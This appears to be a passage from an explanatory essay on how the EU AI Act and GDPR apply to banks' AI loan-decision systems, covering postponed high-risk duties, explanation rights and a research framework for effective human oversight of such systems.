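The EU's AI Act of 2024 places further duties on the suppliers of high-risk systems and on the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on that output too much, and disregard or reverse it.

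Neither article expressly requires a faithful justification. A supplier might comply with Article 13 by stating error rates and known weaknesses, which could help an officer more than a false explanation would. But it would be hard to argue that officers can correctly interpret a refusal if the reason on their screens is regularly not the real cause.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, including those made by a human. Anyone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

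The wording leaves room for the view that reasons are commitments. The bank has to describe the system's role truthfully, but it could present the main elements of the decision as its own official grounds, even if the model's output depended on other factors. The text doesn't settle whether that is enough, and a court might well read "meaningful" as the Court of Justice read it in the GDPR and require the real grounds.

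An amendment in July 2026 postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 13 and 14, according to the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of its laws. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses postponed to December 2027.

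Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. In practice it probably has little effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. The amended transitional rule also exempts systems already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts any loan system that a bank uses today. A court could disagree, since the amendment did not change Article 86 itself.

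| Provision | What it requires | Does it apply to a bank's loan system in October 2026? | Does it require faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision | Yes | Largely, as the Court of Justice reads it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Yes | Not expressly, though contesting a decision depends on knowing its grounds |
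| AI Act, Article 13 | Output that deployers can interpret | No, from December 2027 | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Effective human oversight | No, from December 2027 | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Formally yes, but probably without effect until December 2027 | Unclear |

The GDPR may also change. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a note from the law firm White & Case, reports that GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

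The exemption for older systems gives banks a reason to put off major repairs. Suppose a bank puts its system into service in 2026 and discovers in 2028 that the network has learned the wrong meaning for "stable job". Replacing the network may count as a significant change in design and bring the system under the Act, while leaving the fault alone keeps the exemption. Changing one number in a lending rule seems less likely to count as such a change, so banks have less reason to put off small repairs. Suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

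### Authority, time and competence

Once the postponed duties apply, Article 26 of the Act will also require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what these people need, and evaluates oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

Their framework divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, overseers must have access to signs that something is wrong, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need permission, skill, an understanding of the situation and the willingness to act. The intervention must also be practical, which depends on its cost, the time and effort it takes, and how often it is necessary.

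A justification helps mainly with monitoring. A faithful trace gives an officer more signs to check, but she still needs permission to overrule the system and protection if her manager resents the delay. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's outputs quickly.

Suppose an officer receives 60 recommendations in a seven-hour day and needs half an hour to go through a full credit history. She can check 14 recommendations properly and has no time for the other 46. A bank that expects her to clear all 60 has in effect decided that she will accept most of them unchecked, even if its written policy gives her full authority to refuse. If she is then blamed for a bad loan, she is responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it, the arrangement Gaube and colleagues consider most dangerous.

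They also distinguish at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs, as the loan officer does. In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns across many cases, which can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The bank's two inconsistent loans show why real-time oversight isn't enough, since each officer saw only one file and each file looked fine. An analyst doing systemic oversight could find all 80 approvals above 0.4, but to act on them she would need the power to change the rule or a way to report the problem to someone who has it. If the system keeps approving such loans, the people responsible for compliance need the power to suspend it.

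The framework draws on earlier research and on discussions at a 2025 seminar. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template for planning oversight and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These trials tested whether the template was usable and helped people think through their plans. Success on those measures is weaker evidence than a reduction in harm would be, but the trials did reveal problems, including one in the hiring case. An organisation had formally appointed two overseers, and writing down their roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that neither would feel responsible for stepping in.
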